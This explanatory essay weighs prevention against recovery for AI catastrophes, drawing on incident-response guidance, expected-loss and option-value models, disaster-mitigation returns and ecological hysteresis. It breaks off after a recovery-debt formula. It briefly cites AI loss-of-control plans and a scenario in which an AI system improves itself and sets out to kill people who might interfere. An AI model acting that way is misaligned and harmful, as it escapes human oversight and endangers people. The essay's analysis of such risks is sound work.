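# Is recovering from an AI catastrophe harder than preventing one?

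## What it means to rely on recovery

Whether recovering from an AI catastrophe is harder than preventing one is partly a question about where to put effort. Prevention lowers the chance that a harmful event happens. Recovery restores some or all of what the event damaged, after someone has stopped the damage from spreading. Most fields that deal with accidents use both. A city, for example, has fire codes as well as fire engines and builders. Plans for AI safety mix the two in different proportions. Several accept that some harm will occur, and count on people to notice it, stop it and repair the damage.

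Interest in that kind of plan grew in 2026. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) is a statement of research priorities in AI safety with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The 2025 edition sorted the field into assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling systems after release. The 2026 edition adds a fourth heading, societal resilience, because its contributors concluded from a growing number of misuse and malfunction incidents that prevention alone is insufficient. They expect the most capable AI systems to cause some incidents even with safeguards.

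The contributors themselves point out a weakness in that argument. Developers could have prevented many of the recent incidents with existing methods, but market incentives were too weak to make them do so. Such incidents are evidence about incentives more than about the limits of prevention. Those limits are clearer with open-weight models, whose parameters a developer publishes for anyone to download, copy and run. According to the Singapore Consensus, these models trail the best closed ones by an estimated 3 to 12 months, users can remove their safeguards fairly easily, and their spread after release is irreversible. Bengio and colleagues call research on resilience essential for such models because prevention is so difficult. That means relying on repair even though nobody can restore the conditions that existed before the release.

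### The stages between a fault and a repair

Suppose a pipe inside the wall of a house corrodes and begins to drip. Three months later, a brown stain appears on the ceiling below, and the householder realizes there is a leak. This is detection, and the three months are the detection delay, the time between the start of a harmful process and its recognition by someone able to act. The householder then closes the valve that feeds the pipe. This is containment, which stops a harmful process from spreading without necessarily ending its cause. The pipe still has a hole in it, and the house now has no water. The householder can reopen the valve without restarting the leak only after a plumber removes the cause by replacing the corroded section. Restoration is drying the joists and replastering the ceiling. The last stage is learning, if the householder asks why the pipe corroded and checks the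 others of the same age.

Computer security specialists have worked out the same sequence in more detail. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) sets out the guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Under this guidance, responders detect an incident, contain it, eradicate it (remove what lets the intruder stay or return), restore the damaged systems and pass on what they learned.

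Containment depends on how accurately responders have judged the extent of the intrusion. If they check only the machines they already suspect, they will underestimate it, and it can continue indefinitely on the others. Removing the cause requires both effective containment and a diagnosis, since an intruder may have left several ways back in and responders need to close all of them. These two requirements can conflict. Some organisations let an attacker keep working inside a monitored enclosure to learn more, but Nelson and colleagues warn that the attacker may reach other systems in the meantime.

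Restoring a system depends on removing the cause of the damage and on how long that cause took to detect. A common method is rollback, which returns the system to an earlier saved state. According to the guidance, organisations should inspect their backups for signs of compromise before using them, and fix the root causes before putting a restored system back into use. If an intruder got in three months ago, every copy saved since then may contain the intruder's tools. A long detection delay therefore leaves fewer clean copies to restore from and gives the damage more time to grow.

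Learning requires an accurate record of all this, and the lessons have to come soon enough to be useful. The previous version of the guidance, from 2012, placed learning at the end of a cycle, which suited a time when responders usually finished within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so Nelson and colleagues want responders to share many lessons as soon as they find them.

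The order matters for AI too. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), which sets out a plan for dealing with AI systems that have begun to operate outside human control, warns that lifting containment before neutralising the threat puts everyone back where they were before containment began.

Each stage of recovery depends on the one before, so the whole sequence is less reliable than any single stage. Suppose, for illustration, that detection, containment, removal and restoration each succeed nine times in ten, given that the stage before succeeded. The sequence then succeeds about two times in three, since $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$. Adding layers of prevention increases reliability, because an accident has to get through all of them. Three independent layers that each miss one hazard in ten will together miss one in a thousand. Neither estimate deserves much trust, because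 preventive layers often fail together for a shared reason, and responders get more attempts the more slowly the harm moves.

### What "harder" can mean

Someone who says that recovery is harder than prevention may mean that it costs more. Replacing an old pipe in good time takes one visit from a plumber, while replacing it after three months of dripping takes the same visit plus a ceiling. (Whether prevention is cheaper overall also depends on how many sound pipes people would replace for nothing.)

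The claim may instead be about the chance of success. The plumber may fail to find the leak, or may find only one of two. Nelson and colleagues note that an organisation facing a highly sophisticated intruder whose methods remain partly unknown may have to replace the hardware of every compromised machine. This is presumably because it can never be sure it has cleaned them. Some systems also show hysteresis: they recover only when someone pushes them back further than the point at which they broke. A car that slides into a ditch when one wheel crosses the verge by a hand's width does not come out when someone moves it back a hand's width. Hysteresis makes a repair take more work, and a repair that merely undoes the original mistake can fail.

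A repair can also succeed and still restore less than the event destroyed. If the only prints of the family photographs were in a box under the drip, repairing the plumbing and plaster will not bring them back. Irreversible harm is damage that no available effort can undo within the period that matters. The definition includes a time limit because plenty of damage mends eventually, but too late to help anyone alive now. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) compares kinds of harm by how far people can reverse them, and includes recoveries that may take centuries and stigma that persists after vindication. It describes irreversible harm as ethically graver because it removes the possibility of repair or compensation. The claim about compensation goes too far, since courts award money for injuries that never heal. But money for a lost arm is a substitute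 for the arm, and if substitutes counted as recovery, almost everything would be recoverable.

A harm can be hard to recover from in one of these ways and easy in another. A company that loses its files to ransomware (software that locks files until the owner pays) may face an enormous bill but still get everything back if it has clean backups. A clinic whose patient records leak may be able to fix the security flaw in an afternoon, but the records stay public.

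### Recoverable and existential catastrophes

Recovery is impossible at the far end of this scale, where the outcome is an existential catastrophe. This means human extinction, or humanity's permanent collapse or disempowerment. The philosopher Toby Ord (2020) wrote in *The precipice* that such outcomes all lock humanity into a bad set of futures. That could mean a world without people, a world without civilisation, or a world whose civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form.

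*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets out three conditions for an AI catastrophe, even one on the scale of civilisation, to be recoverable. People must survive. They must keep, or be able to rebuild, enough capacity for a viable civilisation, which need not resemble the present one. They must also keep, or be able to regain, real influence over its direction.

A disaster could therefore kill a great many people and still be recoverable. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg explain in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020) why a global catastrophe would not easily lead to extinction. People are spread across the planet, some go months without outside contact, and some have stored several years of food. To cause extinction, a catastrophe must kill everybody or prevent a long-term recovery.

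Permanent disempowerment, by contrast, could happen without a disaster. People might hand over more and more decisions to AI systems, perhaps growing richer as they did so, until they had no realistic way to take those decisions back. Sienicki and Sienicki add that delegation alone does not amount to disempowerment, since people may keep effective decision rights, replacements for the systems, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Permanent disempowerment is a difficult case for a plan that relies on recovery, because there may be no single incident to detect and each step may seem worthwhile when people take it.

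An existential catastrophe is unrecoverable by definition, so nobody can plan to recover from one. Recovery can only help earlier, by keeping a recoverable catastrophe from becoming unrecoverable. An existential catastrophe also leaves no chance to learn from it and do better next time. Much of the case for accepting small harms depends on survivors having that chance after an ordinary disaster.

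### Three kinds of plan

AI developers and researchers have proposed roughly three kinds of plan that rely on recovery. One is iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of gradually more capable AI systems and using the experience of each to make the next safer. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, presents this as one of its principles in *How we think about safety and alignment*. A developer who follows it counts on correcting some mistakes after release. But OpenAI also holds that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and it layers its defences so that an incident would occur only if all of them failed. It also acknowledges that failures could go as far as "irrecoverable loss of human thriving".

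Other plans, including Gruetzemacher's and those that the research organisations RAND and Apollo Research published in 2025, deal with incidents once they have begun. They address loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Responding helps only when control can be regained. For the other cases, Gruetzemacher proposes hardening infrastructure beforehand so that they do not arise, which amounts to prevention.

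The remaining approach is to build resilience, which means preparing in advance to keep functioning during a shock and to recover after it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, divides the possible measures into those that help a society resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it and adapt afterwards. Against cyberattacks, these might be, respectively, extra login checks, networks that operators can split into isolated parts, offline backups, and incentives to report incidents. Login checks are a form of prevention, so not all money for resilience goes to recovery. The report found little concrete evidence on how well most such measures work against harms from AI.

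Few plans, then, rely on recovery alone, and the issue is how much weight it can bear. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues treat prevention, response and resilience as successive layers of defence against extinction. They regard avoiding catastrophe altogether as the most desirable outcome, and still conclude that it is usually best to invest significantly in all three layers. A simple product shows the attraction of this. Write $C$ for a catastrophe, $G$ for its growth into a global one and $E$ for extinction, where each event requires the one before:

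$$P(E) = P(C) \times P(G \mid C) \times P(E \mid G)$$

Halving any one of the three factors halves the risk of extinction, so a society with good prevention can still gain a great deal from better recovery. But the factors may not be independent. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both the control of AI and recovery from its failures. If prevention fails because those institutions are weak, people will have to rely on the same weak institutions to recover.

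## How to compare the cost of prevention with the cost of recovery

Multiplying the chances of catastrophe, growth and extinction gives only the overall risk of extinction. A fuller comparison of prevention with recovery should also include the cost of prevention and the losses from catastrophes that people recover from.

### An expected-loss model

One way to put these together is

$$\text{expected loss} = K + p\,[\,T + (1-q)\,L\,]$$

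Here $K$ is the cost of prevention and $p$ is the chance of a catastrophe over some period. Every catastrophe causes a loss $T$ from temporary damage and the cost of repairs. People then recover with probability $q$. If they don't, they also suffer a permanent loss $L$.

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe, $p$, is 10% and the chance of recovering from it, $q$, is 90%. The chance of a permanent loss is then $0.1 \times 0.1$, or 1%. Better prevention that halves $p$ to 5% would reduce this to 0.5%, and so would better recovery that halves the chance of failure from 10% to 5%. But only better prevention makes a catastrophe less likely, which is a real advantage because people die even in catastrophes from which their society recovers.

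How much this advantage matters depends on how large $L$ is compared with $T$. If $T$ is 1 unit and $L$ is 10, the expected loss is 0.2 units, leaving aside the cost of prevention. Halving $p$ reduces it to 0.1 and halving the chance of failed recovery reduces it to 0.15, so prevention saves twice as much. If $L$ is 1,000, the expected loss falls from 10.1 units to 5.05 with better prevention and to 5.1 with better recovery, which is almost the same. The gap is 0.05 units in both cases (half of $p \times T$). For ordinary disasters, temporary losses can therefore decide the choice in favour of prevention. For existential catastrophes they make little difference, and the choice depends on which of the two chances is cheaper to reduce.

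The formula omits the cost of preparing to recover, which people pay whether or not the catastrophe comes. It also has no term for permanent losses that happen without a catastrophe, such as gradual disempowerment. Better recovery from catastrophes does not reduce these losses. Sienicki and Sienicki include a term for them in a similar formula for existential risk.

They also point out that successful prevention can lower $q$, the chance of recovering from a catastrophe. Suppose 100 of 1,000 possible futures contain a catastrophe, and people recover in 90 of those but suffer permanent loss in the other 10. If prevention stops 60 of the 90 recoverable catastrophes but only 2 of the other 10, 38 catastrophes remain, and people recover from 30 of them. $q$ has fallen from 90% to 79%, although both kinds of catastrophe have become rarer.

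Prevention can reduce permanent losses much less than it reduces catastrophes. In the same numbers, catastrophes became 62% less common, but permanent losses became only 20% less common. Halving $p$ halves permanent losses only if prevention stops the worst catastrophes as effectively as the mild ones. Safeguards that developers have tuned on frequent, minor AI incidents may not do that.

### When one weakness causes both failures

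Multiplying $p$ by $1-q$ gives the right answer only if $q$ is the chance of recovery in situations where prevention has failed. An estimate of $q$ based on a society's general record of coping can be badly wrong when the same weakness undermines both prevention and recovery.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a country's institutions are weak. If they are weak, the chance of a catastrophe is 40%, and so is the chance that recovery from one would fail. If they are strong, both chances are 2.5%. Averaged over the two cases, each chance is 10%, exactly as in the first example. But the chance of a permanent loss is no longer 1%:

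$$0.2 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 \;+\; 0.8 \times 0.025 \times 0.025 \approx 3.3\%$$

The risk of permanent loss has more than tripled because four-fifths of the catastrophes happen when institutions are weak, which is also when recovery is least likely. But this means that strengthening institutions both helps prevent catastrophes and makes recovery more likely. Halving the chance of weak institutions lowers the risk of catastrophe from 10% to about 6% and the risk of permanent loss to about 1.7%.

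Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call such weaknesses risk factors, and include global catastrophes among them because one disaster can disable the defences against the next. Their example is the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had sent extra traffic there, and the congestion stopped the airport from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off. A disaster can also prevent people from responding to it, so they advise against keeping the plan for a power cut on a computer.

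Measures can also interfere with each other. For example, travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow the research that would make the disease survivable. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave these interactions out of their calculation, so it works best for defences that fail for unrelated reasons.

### Where the next dollar should go

In a 1972 paper, the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker used the term "self-protection" for spending that lowers the probability of a loss, such as buying a burglar alarm, and "self-insurance" for spending that lowers its size, such as installing a sprinkler system. In the formula above, self-protection lowers $p$, while preparing to recover is a form of self-insurance that lowers $T$ or raises $q$.

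Ehrlich and Becker compared self-insurance and self-protection with company insurance. Self-insurance and company insurance are substitutes because each makes the bad outcome less bad. Someone who has plenty of one needs less of the other. Company insurance can, however, encourage self-protection. If the insurer cuts the premium for a house with an alarm, a policyholder has an extra reason to install one.

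*National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) applies these ideas to whole countries. No insurance company could cover the whole planet, because insurers pay people who suffer losses with money from people who don't, and a global catastrophe may leave nobody in the second group. The theory also covers only goods with a market value, which, as the economists Cook and Graham pointed out, leaves out many unique or irreplaceable things. A payment cannot restore these, so insurance loses value for them while prevention keeps its full value.

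Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend that a society dividing its money between prevention and recovery ask how many times it can afford to halve each layer of defence's chance of failure, because halving is worth the same for every layer. Percentage points are a worse measure, since a ten-point cut is worth a lot if the other defences are poor and little if they are good. Trying to reduce a chance of failure that is close to 100% is usually a poor use of money. For example, if a large asteroid hits the Earth, the damage will almost certainly be global whatever people do that day, so it is better to spend on deflecting asteroids beforehand and on securing food for afterwards.

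The advice to spend on every layer of defence follows from diminishing returns. Suppose that halving the chance of catastrophe costs $1 billion the first time and $4 billion the second, and that halving the chance of failed recovery costs $2 billion. A government with $1 billion should put it all into prevention. A government with $3 billion should buy one halving of each, which cuts the chance of permanent loss to a quarter of its original level. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that their argument for spending on every layer holds only for fairly large budgets. They also measure success by extinction risk alone. Anyone who also cares about temporary catastrophes should put a larger share into prevention than this rule suggests.

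### The value of keeping options open

So far the chances have been fixed and known. In practice people learn about a danger over time, and what they learn is useful only if they can still act on it. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out the value of keeping the ability to act on later information. Fisher restates the argument in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997), using a tract of land that its owner can preserve or develop in each of two periods. Development is irreversible. The benefits in the second period depend on an unknown, $\theta$, which the owner learns just before that period begins.

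Write $B_1$ and $B_2$ for the benefits in the two periods, with 0 for preserved land and 1 for developed land. The expected values of waiting and of developing at once are

$$V(\text{wait}) = B_1(0) + E\big[\max\{B_2(0,\theta),\, B_2(1,\theta)\}\big]$$

$$V(\text{develop}) = B_1(1) + E\big[B_2(1,\theta)\big]$$

An owner who waits can choose the better use after learning $\theta$, which is why the maximum is inside the expectation. A careless appraisal replaces the unknown benefits with their averages and then picks the larger, which puts the maximum outside. The difference between these two ways of valuing the wait is the option value:

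$$E\big[\max\{B_2(0,\theta), B_2(1,\theta)\}\big] - \max\big\{E[B_2(0,\theta)],\, E[B_2(1,\theta)]\big\} \;\geq\; 0$$

The value of being able to choose after new information arrives is never negative, because on average that choice is at least as good as one made beforehand. This is true even for someone who is not cautious by temperament and cares only about averages.

For example, a dam in a valley would yield 10 units in the first period and 60 in the second. The untouched valley would yield nothing in the first period and, with equal probability, either 100 or nothing in the second. In the careless appraisal, the untouched valley is worth 50 on average, less than the dam's 60, so building at once looks better, for a total of 70. But an owner who waits will keep the valley if it turns out to be worth 100 and build the dam if it doesn't, which yields 80 on average. The option value of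 20 makes waiting the better choice.

The option to recover can make building at once the better choice again. Suppose the owner could later remove the dam and fully restore the valley for 15. Building at once would then yield 10 in the first period and either 85 or 60 in the second, an average total of 82.5, which beats waiting. If removing the dam restored the valley only half the time, an attempt would yield either 85 or a loss of 15, an average of 35. Keeping the dam is worth 60, so the owner wouldn't try, and waiting would again be better. A means of recovery is therefore a good reason to go ahead sooner if it is dependable, and otherwise may be no reason at all.

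Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed independent learning, in which the information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. Supporters of iterative deployment believe that much of the useful information about AI systems comes only from releasing them. If the owner of the valley would learn nothing by waiting, the option value would be zero and building at once would be the better choice, by 70 to 60. Developers can also learn something from tests before release, so AI probably falls somewhere between independent learning and learning only through release.

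The other complication is that prevention may be irreversible as well. The OECD says the costs of a policy can be irreversible in the same way as investment in a fishing fleet, which its owners cannot easily put to another use. A government that builds a flood barrier it turns out not to need cannot recover what it spent. Delaying expensive precautions can therefore have option value too. If preventing an AI catastrophe costs only money, that loss is much smaller than losing control over the future. But a long delay to a useful technology may also cause deaths, which are irreversible too.

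### What disaster spending has returned

Natural disasters offer something that AI does not yet have, a long record of what precautions cost and what they saved. The best-known American figures come from the National Institute of Building Sciences' *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2019), which compares the cost of building and maintaining protective measures with the future losses that they should avoid. The institute's short summary, *Mitigation Saves* (2020), gives these national averages:

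| Measure | Benefit | Cost | Overall ratio | Lowest and highest ratio by hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting up-to-date building codes | $13 billion a year | $1 billion a year | 11:1 | 6:1 (river flood), 12:1 (earthquake) |
| Building beyond the codes | $16 billion a year | $4 billion a year | 4:1 | 4:1 (earthquake, wildfire), 7:1 (hurricane surge) |
| Retrofitting existing buildings | $2,200 billion | $520 billion | 4:1 | 2:1 (wildfire), 13:1 (earthquake) |
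| Strengthening utilities and transport | $2.5 billion | $0.6 billion | 4:1 | 3:1 (earthquake), 8:1 (river flood) |
| Federal mitigation grants | $160 billion | $27 billion | 6:1 | 3:1 (earthquake, wildfire), 7:1 (river flood) |

The ratio for codes compares buildings of around 1990 with the same buildings designed to the 2018 codes. The ratio for grants covers 23 years of federal spending. According to the Polis Center, which worked on the study, an earlier edition from 2005 considered only grants from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA).

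This kind of ratio depends on what the analysts count as a benefit. In an interim report, the National Institute of Building Sciences (2018) added savings that the 2005 edition had left out, including savings on urban search and rescue and on insurance administration. It also matters who paid for the study. The International Code Council, which writes the model codes, helped fund the part that gave codes the highest ratio in the table. The institute describes the study as independent, and 24 outside experts reviewed it.

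The table is evidence that acting before a disaster is cheaper than paying for the damage. This is a broader claim than that lowering $p$ is better than raising $q$, because acting beforehand does not always prevent the disaster. Bolting a house to its foundations, for example, prevents it from collapsing in an earthquake, but does not prevent the earthquake. The bolts are self-insurance if the event is the earthquake and self-protection if the event is the collapse.

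Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, reached a similar conclusion from actual damage. They sorted US federal programmes into relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control and firefighter training. They tracked spending, damage and votes in more than 3,000 counties across the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, comparing each county with itself over time and adjusting for whatever affected the whole country in a given election. A 1% rise in preparedness spending over two election cycles was associated with about 0.1% less damage in the next cycle.

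Even that small figure is large relative to what the government was spending. One per cent of preparedness spending was $6.7 million, and it avoided $49.4 million in damage, or $7.37 for each dollar. Healy and Malhotra then included benefits in later years, discounting them at 4% a year and assuming that the protective works lose 6% of their value annually, which raised the estimate to about $15 per dollar. The estimate is rough, since the published margin of error for the single-cycle figure of $7.37 runs from about $2 to $13.

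Healy and Malhotra looked separately at preparedness spending meant to improve the response, such as training for emergency crews, and found no additional reduction in damage from it. Relief spending did not reduce later damage either. The preparedness result is weak evidence against preparing to respond, because the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a useful effect and because they measured damage to property and crops. A well-trained crew may save lives or get a town working again sooner without reducing that damage.

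### Why governments spend more on relief

From 1985 to 2004 the US government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness, despite how much a dollar of preparedness seems to save. Preparedness spending fell from 28 cents per dollar of relief in the three years before the 1988 election to about 5 cents in the three years before the 2004 election, even counting new firefighting grants that were mostly related to terrorism.

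Healy and Malhotra's explanation is that voters reward relief. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points there. By their estimate, one extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending won no votes that they could detect. Voters rewarded payments to individuals, but the study found no reward for collective relief such as clearing debris. This suggests that voters may respond to receiving money more than to relief as such.

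*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) argues that voters do care about prevention. In its 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% wanted the government to prioritize prevention over relief and 20% wanted the reverse. This preference largely held when respondents read a list of arguments for relief. Ballot measures to fund disaster prevention also passed as often as others.

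The two results are compatible because Healy and Malhotra measured what voters did, while Gilens and colleagues mostly measured what people wanted once someone had explained the difference between prevention and relief. Few voters get that explanation before an election. Relief follows a disaster that is already in the news, but a levee that holds does not make the news. Gilens and colleagues also cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief.

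On either account, government spending on prevention is a poor guide to what prevention is worth. The same is likely true of AI, where an incident that did not happen is even harder to see than a flood that did not.

### Known hazards and chosen projects

The measured ratios are biased upward because they describe projects that somebody chose to carry out or study, and people tend to choose good ones. Healy and Malhotra note that if the government funds only the most urgent projects, the next one on the list will save less than the average. The National Institute of Building Sciences also selected what it measured. For new buildings that exceed the codes, its analysts added strength or height only as long as each increment paid for itself. The 4:1 ratio for that work therefore does not mean that any extra precaution would return four dollars for every dollar spent.

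The hazards are also familiar. Rivers keep flooding the same valleys, and engineers know from past earthquakes that water heaters fall over and kitchen cupboards fly open. The institute assessed straps and latches for these, among other retrofits. Nobody can calculate a ratio for a danger that nobody has thought of, or count all the money people have spent guarding against dangers that never came. Both omissions make prevention look better than it is.

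There is an omission in the other direction. The United States recovered from every disaster in these studies. Apart from deaths and injuries, the ratios therefore measure avoided temporary losses, and contain nothing like the permanent loss $L$ that dominates the formula in the case of an existential catastrophe. With one bias in favour of prevention and another against it, a ratio of 6:1 for flood and earthquake grants is no basis for expecting 6:1, or any other figure, from AI safety. (The figures for invasive species, which keep spreading after they arrive, raise further difficulties.)

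### The case for trial and error

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, which means predicting dangers and preventing them, with resilience, which means coping with dangers once they appear and learning from them. He thought that modern societies relied too much on anticipation. Because it is hard to know what to prevent, he argued, trial and error usually made people safer.

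He could be right even if preventing a harm is always cheaper than repairing it. Suppose there are 100 conceivable hazards and three will occur, but nobody knows which. Preventing a hazard costs 1 unit and recovering from it costs 10. Someone who studied only the three that occur would report that prevention is ten times cheaper. But a society that wants to be safe in advance has to prevent all 100, at a cost of 100 units, while one that waits and repairs pays 30. The second society can spend the 70 units it saves on whatever comes next, including hazards that were not on the list.

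Wildavsky added that the same thing often creates both safety and danger. A vaccine harms a few people and protects many more. A rule against trying anything until it is proved harmless would block the protection along with the harm, and would also prevent people from learning through experience how to make the thing safer. These forgone benefits belong in $K$, but a tally of prevention budgets would omit them. He also argued that wealth makes people safer, since it pays for hospitals, sound buildings and other resources that help in many kinds of emergencies.

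He accepted that people should prevent dangers they can predict well and know how to address. Building codes for earthquake zones meet both conditions, so their high ratios are consistent with his view. His argument is strongest where dangers are numerous, individually unlikely and poorly understood, which fairly describes many of the everyday harms that AI systems might cause.

But trial and error works only if people survive the errors. If one of the three hazards that occur in the example were fatal to the whole society, waiting would make the society lose everything instead of 30 units. Even if the chance of a fatal error in any single trial is small, the chance of at least one grows over many trials.

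People also need time to notice an error and act on it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe several ways a danger can leave too little time. It may be enormous from the start, like an asteroid. It may grow in a few large steps, leaving few chances to intervene, as when a handful of people start a nuclear war. Or it may spread gradually but go unrecognised for too long, or move faster than anyone can react. In one AI scenario they discuss, a system unexpectedly improves itself and sets out to kill people who might interfere with it. They classify this as a danger that grows either in a few large steps or very fast. They add that what counts as too fast depends on the speed of the response, which technology can improve.

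Wildavsky's argument and the reply to it thus apply to different kinds of errors. Trial and error works well for a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, because the harm is limited, the victims complain and the developer can correct the system. But a developer has to sort errors into survivable and unsurvivable before making them, which requires some anticipation.

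## Ecosystems that do not return when the damage stops

An error can look survivable until someone tries to undo it. Farmers around a shallow lake may let fertiliser run into the water for years with little visible effect. Then the water turns green and murky, and the plants on the bottom die. The water may stay murky even if the farmers go back to the amount of fertiliser they used the year before. This failure to recover when the cause is reversed is called hysteresis, and shallow lakes are its best-known example in ecology.

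### A lake with two resting states

In a clear lake, the plants help to keep the water clear. They take up nutrients, hold the sediment in place and shelter the water fleas that eat algae. Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2001), in *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems*, explain that once the plants are gone, fish keep the water murky, because they eat the water fleas and stir up mud as they feed. Their simplest model of this is

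$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a - bx + r\,\frac{x^p}{x^p + h^p}$$

Here $x$ is the amount of nutrient suspended in algae, which makes the water turbid, and $dx/dt$ is its rate of change over time, $t$. Nutrients enter from outside at rate $a$ and leave the water at rate $b$. The last term is recycling within the lake, which has a maximum rate of $r$. Recycling is weak while $x$ is well below a threshold, $h$, and strong above it. The exponent $p$ sets how abruptly recycling increases.

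Suppose that $b$, $r$ and $h$ are all 1 and $p$ is 8. As the nutrient input $a$ rises from zero, turbidity climbs slowly, reaching 0.77 when $a$ is about 0.66. With any more input, the clear state no longer exists and turbidity jumps to 1.64. Reducing the input to 0.65 does not clear the lake. It stays murky until $a$ falls below about 0.39, which is 41% less than the input at which it turned murky. Turbidity then drops from 1.20 to 0.39.

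Between those two levels of input, the state of the lake depends on its history. When $a$ is 0.5, turbidity settles at 0.50 if it starts below 1 and at 1.45 if it starts above 1. A storm that pushes a clear lake past 1 will leave it murky after the storm has passed. Pushing a murky lake back below 1 will likewise leave it clear, which gives people another way to repair it. Scheffer and colleagues cite whole-lake experiments in which a single removal of a large share of the fish brought back lasting clear water, provided nutrient levels were not too high.

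As a clear lake nears its tipping point, its margin of safety shrinks much faster than its turbidity rises. When $a$ is 0.5, a disturbance has to add about 0.50 to the turbidity to tip the lake, but when $a$ is 0.65, adding 0.11 is enough. The margin has shrunk by almost four-fifths, while turbidity has risen only from 0.50 to 0.71. Someone who monitors the water's clarity will therefore miss most of the danger. Scheffer and colleagues advise managers to control slow changes such as the build-up of nutrients, because managers can measure these but cannot predict storms. This kind of prevention has to begin while the lake still looks healthy.

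The severity of the hysteresis depends on the recycling. If $p$ is 2 instead of 8, the lake has no tipping point and clears along the same path it took to become murky. If $p$ is 8 but $r$ is above about 1.46, a murky lake stays murky even if people cut the input to zero.

The underwater meadows of stoneworts in Lake Veluwe, in the Netherlands, disappeared in the late 1960s and early 1970s as phosphorus increased. They came back in the 1990s, after phosphorus had fallen well below the level at which they had disappeared.

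### How common such thresholds are

Scheffer and colleagues describe similar shifts in other ecosystems. On Caribbean reefs, fishing had removed many of the fish that graze on algae, so much of the grazing was done by one species of sea urchin. Corals were able to recolonise after a hurricane in 1981, but then a disease killed most of the urchins and seaweed overgrew the reefs. The overgrown state sustains itself because grazers find mature seaweed unpalatable and the seaweed keeps young corals from settling. A cloud forest can fail to regrow after felling because the trees collected water from the clouds. Woodlands, savannahs, deserts and oceans may have thresholds too. But a sudden change does not prove that an ecosystem has two stable states, since an ecosystem could respond steeply to a small change in conditions and still recover when that change is reversed. Scheffer and colleagues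 trust the cases in which researchers have seen repeated shifts, identified what maintains each state, and built a model that fits the field data.

Later research suggests that few ecosystems meet that standard. The ecologist Helmut Hillebrand and colleagues examined 36 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones) of how ecosystems respond to human pressure. According to the University of Oldenburg, the great majority found that the strength of the pressure affected the size of the response, but only three found statistical evidence of a threshold. Hillebrand accepts that this method may miss thresholds that exist. In simulations, the team could tell ecosystems with thresholds from those without when the data contained little noise, but field data are rarely that clean. However, studies of sediments, which cover much longer periods, found several past reorganisations of ecosystems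 in response to outside changes. These studies appeared in a journal's *Special feature* on ecological resilience.

Researchers dispute whether even shallow lakes typically have two stable states. Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, analysed 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the United States. The more years of data they averaged for each lake, the more closely the amount of algae followed the amount of nutrients along a single line. With five-year averages, nutrients explained more than 80% of the variation in algae. If two stable states were typical, averaging should instead have separated the lakes into a clear group and a murky group. They also cite a review in which very few of 135 reported regime shifts in fresh water met the criteria for a true one.

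Only 99 of the lakes had five years of data, and a pattern across many lakes cannot rule out hysteresis in a particular one. Still, it would be a mistake to assume that most damaged ecosystems are stuck behind a threshold, or that those without a threshold are safe. In *Are tipping points suitable concepts for developing environmental policies?* (2020), a release from the science news service idw, Hillebrand warns that people who wait for a clear tipping point may overlook small changes that add up, because their idea of a healthy ecosystem changes too.

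### How much comes back

Hysteresis is one reason an ecosystem might not recover. Its species may also be unable to return to the site, or its soil may take centuries to form. Restoration studies measure the combined effect of these causes.

Wetlands are a good test because people have spent so much restoring them, more than $70 billion over 20 years in North America alone. *Structural and Functional Loss in Restored Wetland Ecosystems* (Moreno-Mateos, Power and colleagues, 2012) pooled 124 studies that compared 621 restored or newly created wetlands with 556 reference wetlands, which people had disturbed less. Water levels and flooding returned to normal almost at once, since engineers can control them directly. Birds, fish and other vertebrates took about five years to reach levels similar to those in the reference wetlands, and plants took about 30. On average, measures of plant and animal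 life recovered to only 77% of the reference level. Measures of how the wetlands store and process carbon, nitrogen and other elements reached 74% after 50 to 100 years. Twenty years after restoration, the soil held only half as much carbon as soil in the reference wetlands.

The long-term figures are based on very little data. The 74% comes from seven wetlands, and the data on plants and animals a century after restoration come from three sites. About half of the measurements were from wetlands less than five years old. Moreno-Mateos and colleagues could not determine whether the wetlands were recovering slowly or had settled into a different state, though the difference may not matter to someone who needs the wetland this century.

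A full recovery also has a cost, because people and wildlife go without part of the ecosystem in the meantime. Moreno-Mateos, Barbier and colleagues (2017), in *Anthropogenic ecosystem disturbance and the recovery debt*, call this loss the recovery debt. If $X_r$ is the reference level of some quantity, and $X(t)$ is its level $t$ years after the disturbance ends, the debt over $T$ years is

$$\text{recovery debt} = \int_0^T \big[X_r - X(t)\big]\,dt$$

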